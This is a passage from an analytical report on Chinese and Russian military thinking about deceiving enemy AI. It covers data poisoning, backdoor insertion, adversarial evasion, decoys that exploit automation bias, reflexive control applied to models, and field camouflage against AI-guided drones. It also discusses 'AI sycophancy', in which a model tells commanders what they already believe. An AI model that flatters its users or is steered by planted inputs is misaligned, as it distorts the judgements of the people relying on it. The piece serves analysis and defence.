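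According to the paper, the surest way to "break intelligence" is to attack data, algorithms and computing power at once. There is a good argument for this, because an enemy may be able to work around the loss of one. If false signatures spoil the video, analysts may turn to radar, and if a strike destroys a data centre, the software may run on smaller computers near the front. Simultaneous attacks leave fewer of these alternatives. But the attacks can also interfere with each other. Junk data has no effect on a computer that a missile has already destroyed, and an enemy that notices heavy jamming will be more suspicious of everything its sensors show. A commander attacking a single system would have to choose between misleading it and shutting it down, so the advice makes more sense against a force with many systems, where the attacker can blind some and deceive the rest.

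### How other Chinese studies use the same terms

A 2024 study by PLA researchers, which Defense One mentions without naming its authors, lists data pollution, reversal, backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks on machine-learning models as soft-kill techniques. Most of these correspond to standard terms in civilian research, where data pollution is called poisoning and an adversarial attack usually means evasion. "Reversal" is less clear, but it may mean working backwards from a model's answers to its training data or inner workings. The researchers evidently know the open scientific literature, and their list goes further into attacks on the model itself than most newspaper writing does. The list does not show that the PLA has built a weapon that uses these techniques.

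The 2024 study and the 2025 essay also use "soft kill" differently. In the study it covers poisoned data and backdoors. In the essay, as Defense One presents it, the term falls under attacks on computing power, while poisoned data and crafted inputs fall under those on data and algorithms. Armed forces normally define such terms early in writing doctrine, because units need a shared understanding of their orders. The difference suggests that Chinese authors were still working out the categories in 2025.

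Much of the Chinese research on the subject is more general. Tong and Huang (童 and 黄, 2024), who work at an engineering institute in Chongqing, examine the relation between intelligent attack and intelligent defence in *智能化战争的攻防问题与发展动向*. According to the abstract, the paper analyses combat scenarios, equipment and new technology, and concludes that China should speed up building intelligent forces and a system for attack and defence. The abstract does not explain how to attack an enemy's model.

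### Exercises and products

The best-known evidence of counter-AI methods in practice is an exercise at Zhurihe. Red's decoys drew fire from a Blue force with AI-assisted targeting, exposing Blue's guns. Blue believed its strike had succeeded and was moving to avoid return fire when exercise control stopped the action and announced Blue's losses.

That tactic is sound, but it does not depend on AI, because artillery that fires at dummies gives away its position whether a person or a program chose the target. Defense One does not date the exercise or the equipment, and the explanation comes from the winning commander. The result also depended on umpires' judgments about which guns a real bombardment would have destroyed. The exercise shows that at least one Red commander practised deception against a force that used AI to find targets, but it does not show that PLA units train to a common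 method.

The other training Defense One reports is mostly about seeing through deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so pilots had to tell them apart. PLA air-defence units prioritise stopping aircraft that approach at very low altitude, which related studies describe as a problem of decoys, false signatures and AI-aided recognition. A 2024 naval study presents a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. A force that trains this way expects an enemy to deceive its sensors and must make or borrow decoys for the drills, but none of this training requires an opponent that uses AI.

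The air force's 2025 counter-drone competition is a similar case. It brought together 109 teams from inside and outside the armed forces, according to Huanqiu (环球网), a Chinese news site. The competition covered new ways to counter drones, software that recognises drones and swarms, and contests of one group against another. The air force is plainly looking for new ideas for defeating unmanned systems, but a team that writes better recognition software is improving China's own AI, and Huanqiu's report does not mention a category for attacking an enemy's models.

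Chinese companies also advertise products suited to the essay's methods. Defense One groups them into physical deception, electronic warfare and software. Huaqin Technology sells camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and Yangzhou Spark offers nets, stealth coatings, smoke generators, radar reflectors and devices that simulate signatures. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists false-target generators and radar decoy rounds. Balu Electronics sells simulators that create jamming and interference from many sources at once.

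Armies bought nets, smoke and radar reflectors long before anyone trained a model to find tanks, so an advertisement for them is not evidence that a commander wants to use them against an enemy's AI. Nor is it evidence that the PLA is a customer, which would have to be established from procurement records.

Three Chinese companies market software for defending AI models. Tencent Cloud offers tools that watch a language model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection, tainted data and leaks. Qi'anxin, a security company, sells programs that simulate attacks on models. RealAI's RealSafe automatically generates inputs meant to fool a model and measures how well the model resists them. Defense One observes that using such tools also builds the skills an attacker needs. That is a fair point, but a tester has access to the model, which an attacking army usually lacks.

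### How official these ideas are

*PLA Daily* runs pages for debate. The articles of 2019 to 2021 on forms of war, control of intelligence and false data all appeared on page 7, the paper's "Military Forum". When the paper printed the warning about poisoned data in 2020, one column heading on the page was "contending views". Morris and colleagues also cite page 7 for Kang and Li's essay. Kang and Li were most likely making a case to fellow officers and scholars, with the editors' approval but without the authority to instruct anyone.

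The PLA does not publish its operational regulations, so foreign readers cannot check whether they include the idea. Some indirect evidence suggests that they could. Writers have repeatedly discussed the weakness of data-driven systems since at least 2020, and the proposals are consistent with the Party's line on intelligentization and with systems confrontation. But different people wrote these articles, and most gave the subject only a paragraph or two.

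Outside analysts read the same material differently. Defense One concludes that the PLA "defines the adversary's AI as a target set", assigns work against each part, and is already putting the ideas into action. Goldstein, whose remarks appeared the day after the essay, also thought the PLA had been "moving swiftly" towards anti-AI tactics, and was struck by its combination of hard and soft methods. Morris and colleagues are more restrained. In their summary, the essay calls for developing strategies against AI, which suggests that, in the essay's view, China did not have them yet. They were more impressed by how frankly the series as a whole described the PLA's trouble with incompatible equipment, isolated data systems and officers who lack technical skills.

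The more cautious reading fits the evidence better. Defense One's examples are decoys, drills and products that would be useful against AI, but it cites no order assigning anyone to counter AI. Others also tend to broaden the claim when they repeat it. In July 2025, *راهبرد ضد هوش مصنوعی چین در میدان نبرد*, published by Iran's Mehr News, presented the same three targets as part of a Chinese grand strategy and attributed them to Chinese military and academic institutions in general.

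Specialists who study the PLA's wider use of AI are cautious about how much anyone can know. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, finds that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. Experts told Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, that the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear despite its public displays of drones and robot dogs. China wants foreigners to see those weapons, but methods for fooling an enemy's model would be harder still to observe. They lose much of their value once the enemy knows about them, so an army that had good ones would have strong reason to keep them secret.

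## Chinese cognitive warfare and the commander who relies on AI

Fooling a model helps an attacker mainly because somebody acts on the model's output. Chinese military writers have a separate body of theory about attacks on how people perceive, judge and decide, which they call cognitive domain operations or cognitive warfare. Gertz (ガーツ, 2026), in *AIで「認知戦」強化へ 米国防総省が新たな取り組み*, a Japanese newspaper column, quotes Chinese military documents that define these as operations that act directly on human will, belief, thought and psychology to change an opponent's perceptions, and through them its decisions and actions. Gertz also quotes the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, which says the purpose is to subdue the enemy without fighting. Gertz does not name the military documents, so the definition could come from doctrine or from one officer's article.

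### A public, a commander and a machine

Cognitive warfare can target a whole population. Taiwan's National Security Bureau accuses China of using big data, generative AI and suspicious accounts to spread doubt about the United States, the armed forces and the government. Chang Hou-kuang, who works for a Taiwanese aircraft manufacturer, argued in an opinion article that Beijing only needs people in Taiwan to stop trusting anyone, not to believe what it says. A calm post that only "asks questions" may erode trust more than an angry one.

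An attack on a commander targets one person and perhaps a single decision. In *New Tech, New Concepts*, Takagi retells a scenario by the Chinese strategist Pang Hongliang. A tiny unmanned device, perhaps disguised as a small animal, gets into the room of a president or a senior commander. At the right moment it threatens the target or the target's family, and it can deliver its demands through projected text, voices and images. The attacker's AI is the weapon, and the victim need not use any AI.

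The software that advises a commander has no will or beliefs, so under the definition Gertz quotes it can only be a means of influencing the person who uses it. Attacking it requires some knowledge of its data, sensors or model, which a propagandist does not need. Propaganda may also take years to change opinion, whereas a corrupted recommendation either misleads the staff that day or fails.

### How closely Chinese authors connect them

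Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng draw the clearest link between the commander and the software in a November 2026 article in *PLA Daily*. They argue that in earlier wars the commander at the top of the chain was the "cognitive subject", the one who perceives and judges, and that AI makes the cognitive subject a fusion of human and machine, in which machines handle quantities and people make qualitative judgements. Algorithms rate each piece of information for reliability and timeliness and discard the noise, so the commander receives cleaned and ranked information instead of raw data.

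Zhang and Meng's account implies that if part of an army's perception takes place in software, corrupting the software is an attack on the army's cognition. They present the fusion as a strength, however, and expect soldiers, drones and lower headquarters to keep sharing information and making judgements even if the enemy knocks out a command post. This helps against a missile but probably not against false data, because the system they describe constantly sends an updated picture to every node. A decoy that gets through the filter would appear on all the screens.

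Zhang and Meng also use "cognition" differently from the writers Gertz quotes. They mostly describe how China's own forces will understand a battle. They discuss the enemy's mind more briefly, for example when they suggest that algorithms could work out an opponent's habits of command from large amounts of communications data.

Outside writers tend to join these ideas into one programme. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, concludes that direct control of the enemy's will is the core of intelligentized warfare. He relies heavily on a book by Pang but cautions that its methods are not an official plan. He gives the example of *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two Chinese air force colonels, which foreigners mistook for national strategy after an English edition acquired the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*.

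But Takagi then writes that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has officially adopted the theory Pang had studied for almost two decades. His evidence is the 2019 defence white paper, but the government could have adopted the term without adopting Pang's ideas about robots. The researchers' definition that Takagi quotes is close to Li Minghai's, in which cognition is only one of several domains. Takagi is also unsure that the idea would work. He compares it with Giulio Douhet's prediction in the 1920s that bombing capitals from the air would terrify citizens into forcing their governments to make peace, which he thinks the Second World War disproved.

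In *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says the PLA defines AI-driven cognitive warfare as the systematic use of AI, big data and psychological operations to manipulate perceptions, degrade decisions and control information. The paper calls this a doctrine but gives no source for the definition. Its account also includes personalised propaganda, wargaming software and automated planning for the PLA's own commanders. China may well be working on all of these, but the fact that they all use AI is weak evidence that they belong to a single plan.

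### From a false report to a distrusted machine

An attack on software can become an attack on the people who use it. In a hypothetical case, a division is defending a coast with a northern and a southern beach. Its decision-support system combines drone detections, intercepted radio traffic and reports from informants. The enemy plans to land in the south, so it moors decoy landing craft off the northern beach, transmits the radio traffic of an imaginary headquarters and lets an informant see the decoys.

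The software starts with even odds between the two beaches. Suppose each type of report is three times as likely to point to a beach when the landing is coming there as when it is coming at the other. If the software treats the three reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 × 3, which makes the north 27 times as likely as the south, a probability of about 96%. But all three reports come from one enemy plan. Counted as a single piece of evidence, they would give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and a staff that suspected a trick would put the probability lower still. Nobody has tampered with the model and its arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the reports are independent is false.

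The staff now sees a recommendation to send the reserve north, with 96% beside it. Checking the drone pictures would take an hour, and the reserve must leave within 20 minutes. The system has usually been right, so the officers accept the recommendation. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, uses the standard term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's recommendations even when they are wrong. Time pressure makes this bias worse, because the staff has no time to look for reasons to disagree.

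Suppose enemy decoys lead an AI system to warn of a landing in the north. The commander sends the reserve there, the enemy lands in the south, and by evening the officers know about the decoys. A week later the software, using genuine reports, correctly warns of a second landing, this time in the north. The officers distrust the warning because the first one was wrong, so they wait until a patrol has seen the ships. The reserve arrives hours late, a delay the enemy gained without using any more decoys.

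An invented example shows why both reactions help the attacker. Suppose the staff chooses the right beach 60% of the time when it works alone, and the software is right 80% of the time with sound data and 40% with corrupted data.

| Data reaching the software | Correct choices if the staff follows it | Correct choices if the staff ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 60 |
| Corrupted | 40 | 60 |

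The staff makes 20 fewer correct choices in 100 if it either follows corrupted advice or ignores sound advice. An attacker can therefore exploit the staff's trust first and benefit from its distrust afterwards.

On these numbers, staffs may also give up on a system too soon. If the enemy corrupts a share $p$ of the recommendations, a staff that always follows them makes $80 - 40p$ correct choices in 100. This falls to 60, the staff's own record, only when $p$ reaches one half, and a single exposed deception is poor evidence that the enemy is corrupting half the recommendations. But a competent enemy would save its decoys for the most important battle, so an average over many decisions understates the danger. And if a staff's unaided judgement was already better than the software's, the staff benefits when an enemy discredits the software.

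The attacker loses its advantage if officers can tell which row of the table describes their situation. Several of the PLA's proposals for its own commanders amount to teaching them to do this.

### Teaching officers to overrule the machine

In April 2025, according to Defense One, *PLA Daily* warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in their systems' training data. It proposed training commanders to judge when to trust AI and when to overrule it. Instructors would add deception to simulations and run war games with people and machines together, so that operators practise recognising and rejecting bad advice.

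Later commentary called for "cognitive consistency" between operator and tool. This seems to mean that the officer and the software should work from a compatible understanding of the situation, and that the officer should know how the software reaches its answers. In the related exercises, designers build enemy behaviour into a war game, and the officers and software must plan quickly. Instructors can then see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and ask for the reason. Recent guidance also tells units how to collect, label and track data. The results feed into later scenarios, post-exercise reviews and performance scores, so an override could count towards an officer's marks.

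An officer's reason for rejecting a recommendation matters because the officer can be right by luck. In the coastal case, an officer who rejects it after noticing that the "landing craft" have not moved with the tide has learned something useful for the next battle, unlike one who rejects it out of habit.

Scoring must penalise officers for rejecting sound advice as well as for missing deceptions. Suppose an exercise contains 20 recommendations, ten of them based on false data. If instructors count only the deceptions caught, an officer who rejects all 20 gets full marks and goes to war with a habit of rejecting sound advice, which helps the enemy. The exercise should also include long stretches in which the software is right, since officers who meet a trick in every second scenario will probably learn to expect one that often.

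These proposals show that some PLA writers take attacks on their own AI seriously, and they are consistent with PLA air force drills that use real and fake targets. They don't show how many units train this way or whether the training works.

### Software that agrees with its user

In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned of "AI sycophancy", the tendency of a model to endorse what its user already thinks even when the facts contradict it. An AI tool's agreement is worth little to an officer if the tool is only repeating the officer's opinion. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper called sycophancy a "severe threat" now that the armed forces rely more on automated systems.

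The newspaper blamed the problem on training methods and human feedback. Developers of language models commonly ask people to compare answers, then adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. People often like to hear that they are right, so the model can learn to agree with them. In command, intelligence assessment and wargaming, this could create an "information cocoon" in which the software distorts its assessments to support a choice the commander has already made and leaves out the alternatives. The newspaper expected more tactical and strategic miscalculation, leading to more losses and collateral damage.

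AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, an Italian account, adds that officers may check AI output less and so miss misleading information. It quotes a passage that calls sycophancy a cognitive weapon of "soft death", probably a translation of the PLA's term "soft kill".

An AI assistant's sycophancy arises without enemy action, so by itself it is a defect and not counter-AI, but an enemy could exploit it. If the defending general already expects a northern landing and asks his assistant to confirm it, the enemy may need only a few decoys to mislead him, where it would have needed many against a neutral system. Feeding an opponent whatever will lead it to the choice the attacker wants is close to what Soviet and Russian theorists call reflexive control.

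The remedies reported by AGC Communication News include giving military models "anti-sycophancy" training before deployment and testing whether they keep to the facts under pressure, for instance when a tester repeatedly insists on a false claim. Systems that support command or intelligence should have to show their main assumptions, the evidence against their conclusion, alternative scenarios, risks and evidence that a person can verify. Units should also routinely check one model against another, run war games against an opposing side and keep human supervision.

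The duty to show assumptions looks the most useful of these. In the coastal case, an officer would have seen the words "three independent reports" and might have asked whether they were independent. Checking with a second model would have helped much less, since both models would have received the same false reports. Two models trained on similar feedback may also flatter in similar ways.

Concern about sycophancy extends beyond the PLA. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), published ten months earlier, presents research by Kwik on military assistants that tell their users what they want to hear. He also recommends better design and training. The Dutch army is developing its own assistant, DefGPT. The Chinese warning is therefore reasonable even if no failure in a Chinese headquarters prompted it, and the reports of the warning mention no such failure.

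### The dispute over AI and command

Chinese officials say that people must stay in charge. Lieutenant General He Lei called in 2024 for strict limits on AI in war, according to Defense One. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, warned against letting AI influence war decisions excessively or letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. He was stating an official position, but in answer to a question about American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, and his answer gives PLA staffs little guidance on using their own software.

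There is more disagreement within the PLA about how far to rely on AI. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, an Indian analysis, cites Wang Ronghui, a scholar formerly associated with the PLA's armoured forces academy. Wang accepts that working with machines makes fighting more efficient, but argues that winning depends on human initiative and creativity. The analysis also finds that PLA writings often treat AI as a quick way to make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience.

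*PLA Daily* has published both enthusiastic and cautious views of AI. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that in April 2026 the newspaper urged faster adoption because it saw the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as a turning point. On 5 November a contributor argued that AI makes the battlefield more transparent but embeds less visible uncertainty in every link of the chain of command. Zhang and Meng's optimistic essay followed on 24 November. On 3 December another contributor wrote that the answer to algorithms is to reaffirm human judgement, since only people can understand complex situations and bear final responsibility.

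Claims about the software deserve caution. A Russian news report describes a "digital chief of staff" from China's National University of Defense Technology, which supposedly outperformed five officers with 12 years' service in simulated landings. The report says both that the system decided 43% faster than the officers and that it enabled commanders to act 43% faster, so it is unclear whether the software competed with them or assisted them. It reportedly stayed more than 90% accurate under radio interference. That figure doesn't show how the system would handle decoys, because they supply convincing false information, while interference only removes information.

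Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that politics is pushing Xi to rely on AI, even as the army's newspaper insists that it cannot replace commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Their removal left only Xi and a career discipline inspector on the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Xi could fill the vacancies at one meeting of the Party's Central Committee but had not done so by August. Lim interprets the purges as a sign that Xi distrusts his officers, and the investment in AI as a sign that he hopes machines will make up for them.

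Lim builds on work by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and suggested that the leadership might use decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim also searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles by keyword. The number mentioning AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The number stating that a human commander keeps the final authority rose from 45 to 153, or from 4.7% to 6.1% of the AI articles. Lim accepts that the counts show what the Chinese military is willing to print, not what its officers privately think.

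His account of Xi's motive is plausible but hard to prove. Armies whose governments trust their officers also buy decision-support systems, and the Party was already calling for intelligentization in 2020. Competition with the United States would also explain much of the spending.

The second part of his argument doesn't depend on motive. Decision-support software often relies on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report what the leadership wants to hear, and the software then learns from those reports. Systems that work mainly from sensors, such as those that recognise targets, are much less exposed to this problem. Lim found about 340 articles linking AI to the quality of data, and increasing mentions of fabricated data, but no article that connected false reports written under political pressure to the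 data that military AI needs. Writers may not have noticed the connection, or they may not be allowed to publish it.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute makes a similar point about filtered intelligence, and proposes that the United States and its allies worsen the problem by planting false indicators in the open sources that Chinese models use. If internal reports are already unreliable, planted data would probably be harder to detect, because analysts would be used to conflicting figures.

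The same pressure threatens the training remedies. An officer who overrides the software in an exercise leaves a record of disagreeing with a system that senior leaders may trust more than they trust him. Accepting its advice is safer for his career in peacetime. Exercise scores are also unreliable. The Asia Society's *PLA Watch #22* (2026) discusses a Chinese article conceding that the PLA has relied on individual exercise scores, which probably inflate its sense of accomplishment. A unit that wants good marks for spotting deception can tell its officers in advance where the decoys are. The leadership evidently worries about such cheating, since the disciplinary regulations it issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results".

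## Russian deception traditions applied to machines

Soviet officers and scientists developed theories of deception decades before armies used machine learning. Maskirovka is the practice of hiding one's forces and showing the enemy false ones, and reflexive control is a theory of how to lead an enemy to a particular decision. Both were meant for use against people, so it is not obvious how much of either applies to software.

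### Maskirovka

The Russian word *maskirovka* covers concealment, imitation and disinformation in support of military operations. *A Little Masquerade* (Maier, 2016), a monograph by a US Army officer, borrows a definition from a 1988 article on Soviet practice, in which maskirovka hides the position, make-up, condition and intentions of one's own forces and tries to make the enemy commit errors he would otherwise avoid. Causing the enemy to send his reserves to the wrong place may achieve more than hiding a tank so that it survives.

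*Maskirovka* (Borisov, 2024), a Romanian study, traces the principles of Russian military deception to the Red Army's Field Regulations of 1933 and describes several techniques. A force can hide equipment under nets or in farm sheds, or set out dummies and add signs of activity around them. It can also bury true information under a mass of other material to overload the enemy's machines or staff. Some Russian theorists now want to restore the narrow meaning of maskirovka, concealment, and use *obman* (deceit) for the whole field. Most writers in English still use maskirovka in the wider sense.

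The Soviet offensive in Belarus in the summer of 1944, Operation Bagration, shows the techniques working together. The Germans expected the main attack further south, in Ukraine, and Soviet planners reinforced that expectation. The high command ordered an army group in the far south to simulate a concentration of eight or nine divisions. Troops set out dummy tanks and guns and moved real men and vehicles among them. They guarded the dummies with real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols, because German pilots would expect a genuine force to be defended. In Belarus, units moved by night and kept their radios silent. The Germans sent much of their armour in Belarus south shortly before the attack, and within weeks the Red Army had destroyed most of the German army group there. The Red Army also had a large advantage in men and tanks, so nobody can say how much the deception contributed to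 the victory.

The anti-aircraft guns are the most instructive detail for anyone planning to deceive software. A model that labels one photograph at a time would label a good dummy tank as real even without the guns, but a system that compares several kinds of report might not.

### Reflexive control

Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet theorist who later moved to the West, began developing reflexive control in the 1960s. According to *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004), he defined it as a process in which one enemy passes to another "the reasons or bases for making decisions". The opponent's own reasoning then leads him to the move the deceiver wants.

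Suppose a commander must send 100 supply trucks to the front by a river road or a forest road. He always picks whichever road he expects will get more trucks through. His enemy has hidden an ambush in the forest and placed four dummy guns above the river, where the commander's reconnaissance will find them.

| Road | Trucks that would really arrive | Commander's estimate without the dummy guns | Commander's estimate with them |
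|---|---|---|---|
| River | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Forest | 40 | 80 | 80 |

Without the dummy guns, the commander would have taken the river road and lost ten trucks. With them, he compared 50 with 80, took the forest road and lost 60. The deceiver changed one number in the commander's estimates without changing the roads. To do this, the deceiver had to know how the commander ranked his options and which signs he would notice and believe. A commander who cared more about speed than about losses might have ignored the guns.

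Russian theorists use the word "filter" for the concepts, knowledge and experience with which a commander separates true reports from false ones. The deceiver's main task is to find the filter's weak point. Thomas writes that in the information age the filter consists of computers as well as people.

Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian military author, ranks opponents by their "degree of reflex", which measures how far each side takes the other's thinking into account. A side that ignores its opponent's thinking has a degree of zero. Suppose a deceiver puts dummy guns above a river road so that an enemy commander will avoid it. The deceiver has a degree of one, because he predicts the commander's choice but assumes that the commander is not thinking about him. If the commander also has a degree of one, he asks why the enemy left its guns so easy to see, and uses the road anyway. A deceiver with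 a degree of two expects this, and puts real guns above the river, badly hidden, so that the commander will dismiss them as dummies.

Major General M. D. Ionov wrote about the subject in *Voennaya Mysl* (*Military Thought*), the leading Russian journal of military theory. When he began in the 1970s, no Soviet military encyclopedia listed reflexive control, so he wrote about "control of the enemy" instead. He later sorted its methods into four groups:

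- pressure, such as threats, ultimatums and shows of force;
- a false picture of the situation, using mock installations or documents lost on purpose;
- influence on the enemy's way of deciding, for example by publishing a distorted doctrine;
- changes to the time the enemy has to decide, for example by opening an attack unexpectedly.

There is little proof that reflexive control works as its theorists describe. Thomas reports that some Russians consider the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s for a shield against nuclear missiles, a classic use of it because it drew the Soviet Union into spending that exhausted its economy. But almost any serious mistake looks like reflexive control in hindsight. Without the planners' records, an observer cannot tell whether they predicted their enemy's reasoning or were lucky.

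### When the opponent is a model

A trained model applies a fixed rule to turn inputs into outputs. It has no beliefs about the deceiver and cannot consider whether guns were left easy to see on purpose, so its degree of reflex is always zero. A deceiver facing a model that acts alone therefore never needs to go beyond the first degree.

How well the rest of the theory applies depends on what the software does. A program that plans routes by estimating losses and choosing the lowest fits the table exactly, and would have sent the trucks into the forest just as the commander did. An image classifier fits badly because it has no options to compare and no payoffs. Repainting a tank so that the classifier labels it a truck is an evasion attack. It gives the classifier no reason for the choice, so Lefebvre's theory adds nothing to the explanation. Many military systems combine a classifier with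 an officer or a planning program that acts on its reports. The classifier is then part of the commander's filter, and an enemy who has captured a copy can search it for weak points at leisure, which he could never do with the commander's mind.

Some of Ionov's methods also apply to machines better than others. Threats have no effect on a model. A false picture of the situation can deceive it directly, and a distorted doctrine resembles data poisoning if the model learns from what its enemy publishes or does. Shortening the time to decide mostly affects the staff who check the model's answers.

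Thomas writes that reflexive control can be used against computer-based decision-makers as well as human ones. Leonenko was less sure. He thought computers could hinder it, because they process data and calculate options so fast that deception is easier to detect, although he also thought a machine's lack of intuition might sometimes help the deceiver. He was writing before modern image models existed, but each point still holds for a different kind of deception. Software can compare thousands of reports and detect that a fictitious brigade's radio traffic does not match its movements, but it will probably miss that the enemy left a gun in a suspiciously convenient place.

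*Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations* notes that Russian theory treats information as both technical data and the content of people's minds. On that view, feeding false data to a computer and misleading a general are the same activity, so a Russian theorist should find it easy to extend traditional ideas about deception to AI.

### What Russian authors have written about deceiving AI

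Few Russian authors appear to have done so in public. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, examined articles in Russian military and security journals from January 2014 to October 2024. They identified seven assumptions about AI that run through the debate:

- AI will speed up and improve command.
- Robots will fill the battlefield.
- AI offers a weaker power a cheap way to offset a stronger one.
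- Information superiority decides wars.
- AI will change the nature of military power.
- AI may upset nuclear deterrence.
- Russia needs its own AI to remain a sovereign great power.

The list does not include deceiving an enemy's AI, though this would fit the third assumption well. Russian thinking on asymmetric responses favours cheap, surprising measures that exploit an opponent's weaknesses. The survey's closest mention is a prediction that advanced combat robots will resist manipulation, which concerns defending Russia's own machines.

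The survey looked for ideas that many authors share, so it could have passed over a few isolated articles. It could also have missed classified work, since the defence ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022 that appears to be secret. But other collections give a similar impression. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) translated several journal articles written after the invasion of Ukraine, including a forecast of future conflicts and a study of counter-drone systems. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggested in 2021 that Russia could make electronic warfare more effective by combining it with deception and reflexive control. It inferred this from Russian habits rather than from a Russian plan.

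The clearest exception is *Battlefield informatization*, an article in the Russian journal *National Security* by Oleg Tikhanychev, a manager at the Russian technology company Technoserv. Tikhanychev proposes controlling the enemy's decisions by choosing what the enemy's automated systems collect. He sets aside hacking, which changes data inside those systems, and the familiar kind of deception, which aims directly at a commander. Existing methods, he argues, "were developed exclusively by man and against man", and an army that considers only human decision-makers condemns itself to defeat.

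Tikhanychev treats the enemy's software as a "black box" and poses an inverse problem, in which the deceiver starts with the output he wants and works back to an input that produces it. He suggests writing this as a "Hoare triple", a computer science notation that links the conditions before a program runs, the program itself and the conditions afterwards. The deceiver controls only part of the input and has to calculate that part.

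The supply trucks show what the calculation involves. Suppose that planning software chooses the route, and that it lowers its estimate for a road by ten trucks for every gun reported beside it. The deceiver cannot alter the roads, but he can alter the number of guns $g$ that the software sees above the river. He wants the forest road's estimate to be higher, so he needs

$$90 - 10g < 80,$$

which is true for any $g$ above 1. Two dummy guns are enough, and the other two in the example were wasted.

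The calculation is easy only because the rule is known. Tikhanychev responds that developers seldom build an AI system from nothing. They usually start from one of a few ready-made models, so an opponent who obtains a sample can study how it behaves. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the products he lists, among them ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, are civilian services for producing text and pictures, and a model that an army trains on its own secret data may behave quite differently. He concedes that uncertainty in the source data makes the task hard.

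His evidence that machines can be steered from outside is also civilian. He mentions patterns that stop recognition software from seeing an object, prompts sold online that switch ChatGPT into other modes, and American protesters who stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. He offers no test or software for wartime use, and says it is too early to judge whether recent conflicts show signs of such methods.

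Tikhanychev claims to be the first to formulate the task, though only in its most general form. Chinese authors had already warned about poisoned military data in 2020, so the claim can hold at most for Russian writing. Even there, he was not alone in writing about the narrower subject of camouflage. He co-wrote a 2023 article on concealing objects, which he cites for the patterns. Two Ukrainian researchers, Tsybulia and Volokyta (2023), also reviewed ways to hide military objects from detection by AI. Neither Tikhanychev's employer nor his journal represents the Russian armed forces, so his article is personal opinion and has less official backing than the essays in *PLA Daily*.

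### Tyres, painted aircraft and striped trucks

Russian forces have nevertheless tried several tricks in the field that look like counter-AI. In August 2023, satellite images showed bombers at the Engels air base with old car tyres covering their wings and the tops of their fuselages. Observers first guessed that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones or break up their heat signature. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, recalls that his publication, TWZ, suggested instead that the tyres were meant to defeat image matching. Some Ukrainian missiles and drones find their targets by comparing what the camera sees with stored images, and the tyres would make an aircraft look different from those images.

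A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described tyres on a plane's wings as a "classic unclassified example" of a problem for many computer vision models. TWZ and The Defense Post took her remark as support for the image-matching explanation. It is good evidence that tyres confuse some models, but weaker evidence of what the Russian air force intended, and she gave no figures for weapons that missed. The Ukrainian weapons' method of matching images is also not public. If a seeker compares outlines using rules that engineers wrote, the tyres are a countermeasure but not counter-AI.

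The Russian air force also painted pictures of aircraft on the ground. At least 12 Russian air bases had done this, according to a British defence ministry report cited by The Defense Post. RFE/RL reports that Russian bases have painted outlines of submarines as well as aircraft to lure missiles onto empty concrete. A painted aircraft has no height and none of the heat of a recently used engine, and its painted shadow points the wrong way for most of the day. A missile that checks a single image from above might mistake it for a real aircraft, but an analyst with several satellite photographs probably would not. No public source reports a missile that hit a painted aircraft because of the paint.

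The striped trucks are the strongest case of Russian deception applied to machines. In late May 2026 pictures appeared of Russian Ural and KAMAZ lorries with white paint over their dark green, some in zebra stripes and others in a swirling, leaf-like pattern. The paint covered even the wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then using drones to destroy trucks up to 200 km behind the front, on roads that civilians also use. One of these drones is the Hornet, an American polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000. Its software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone completes the attack by itself, so one person could oversee several drones. Some experts think the Hornet can also find and strike targets without an operator, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

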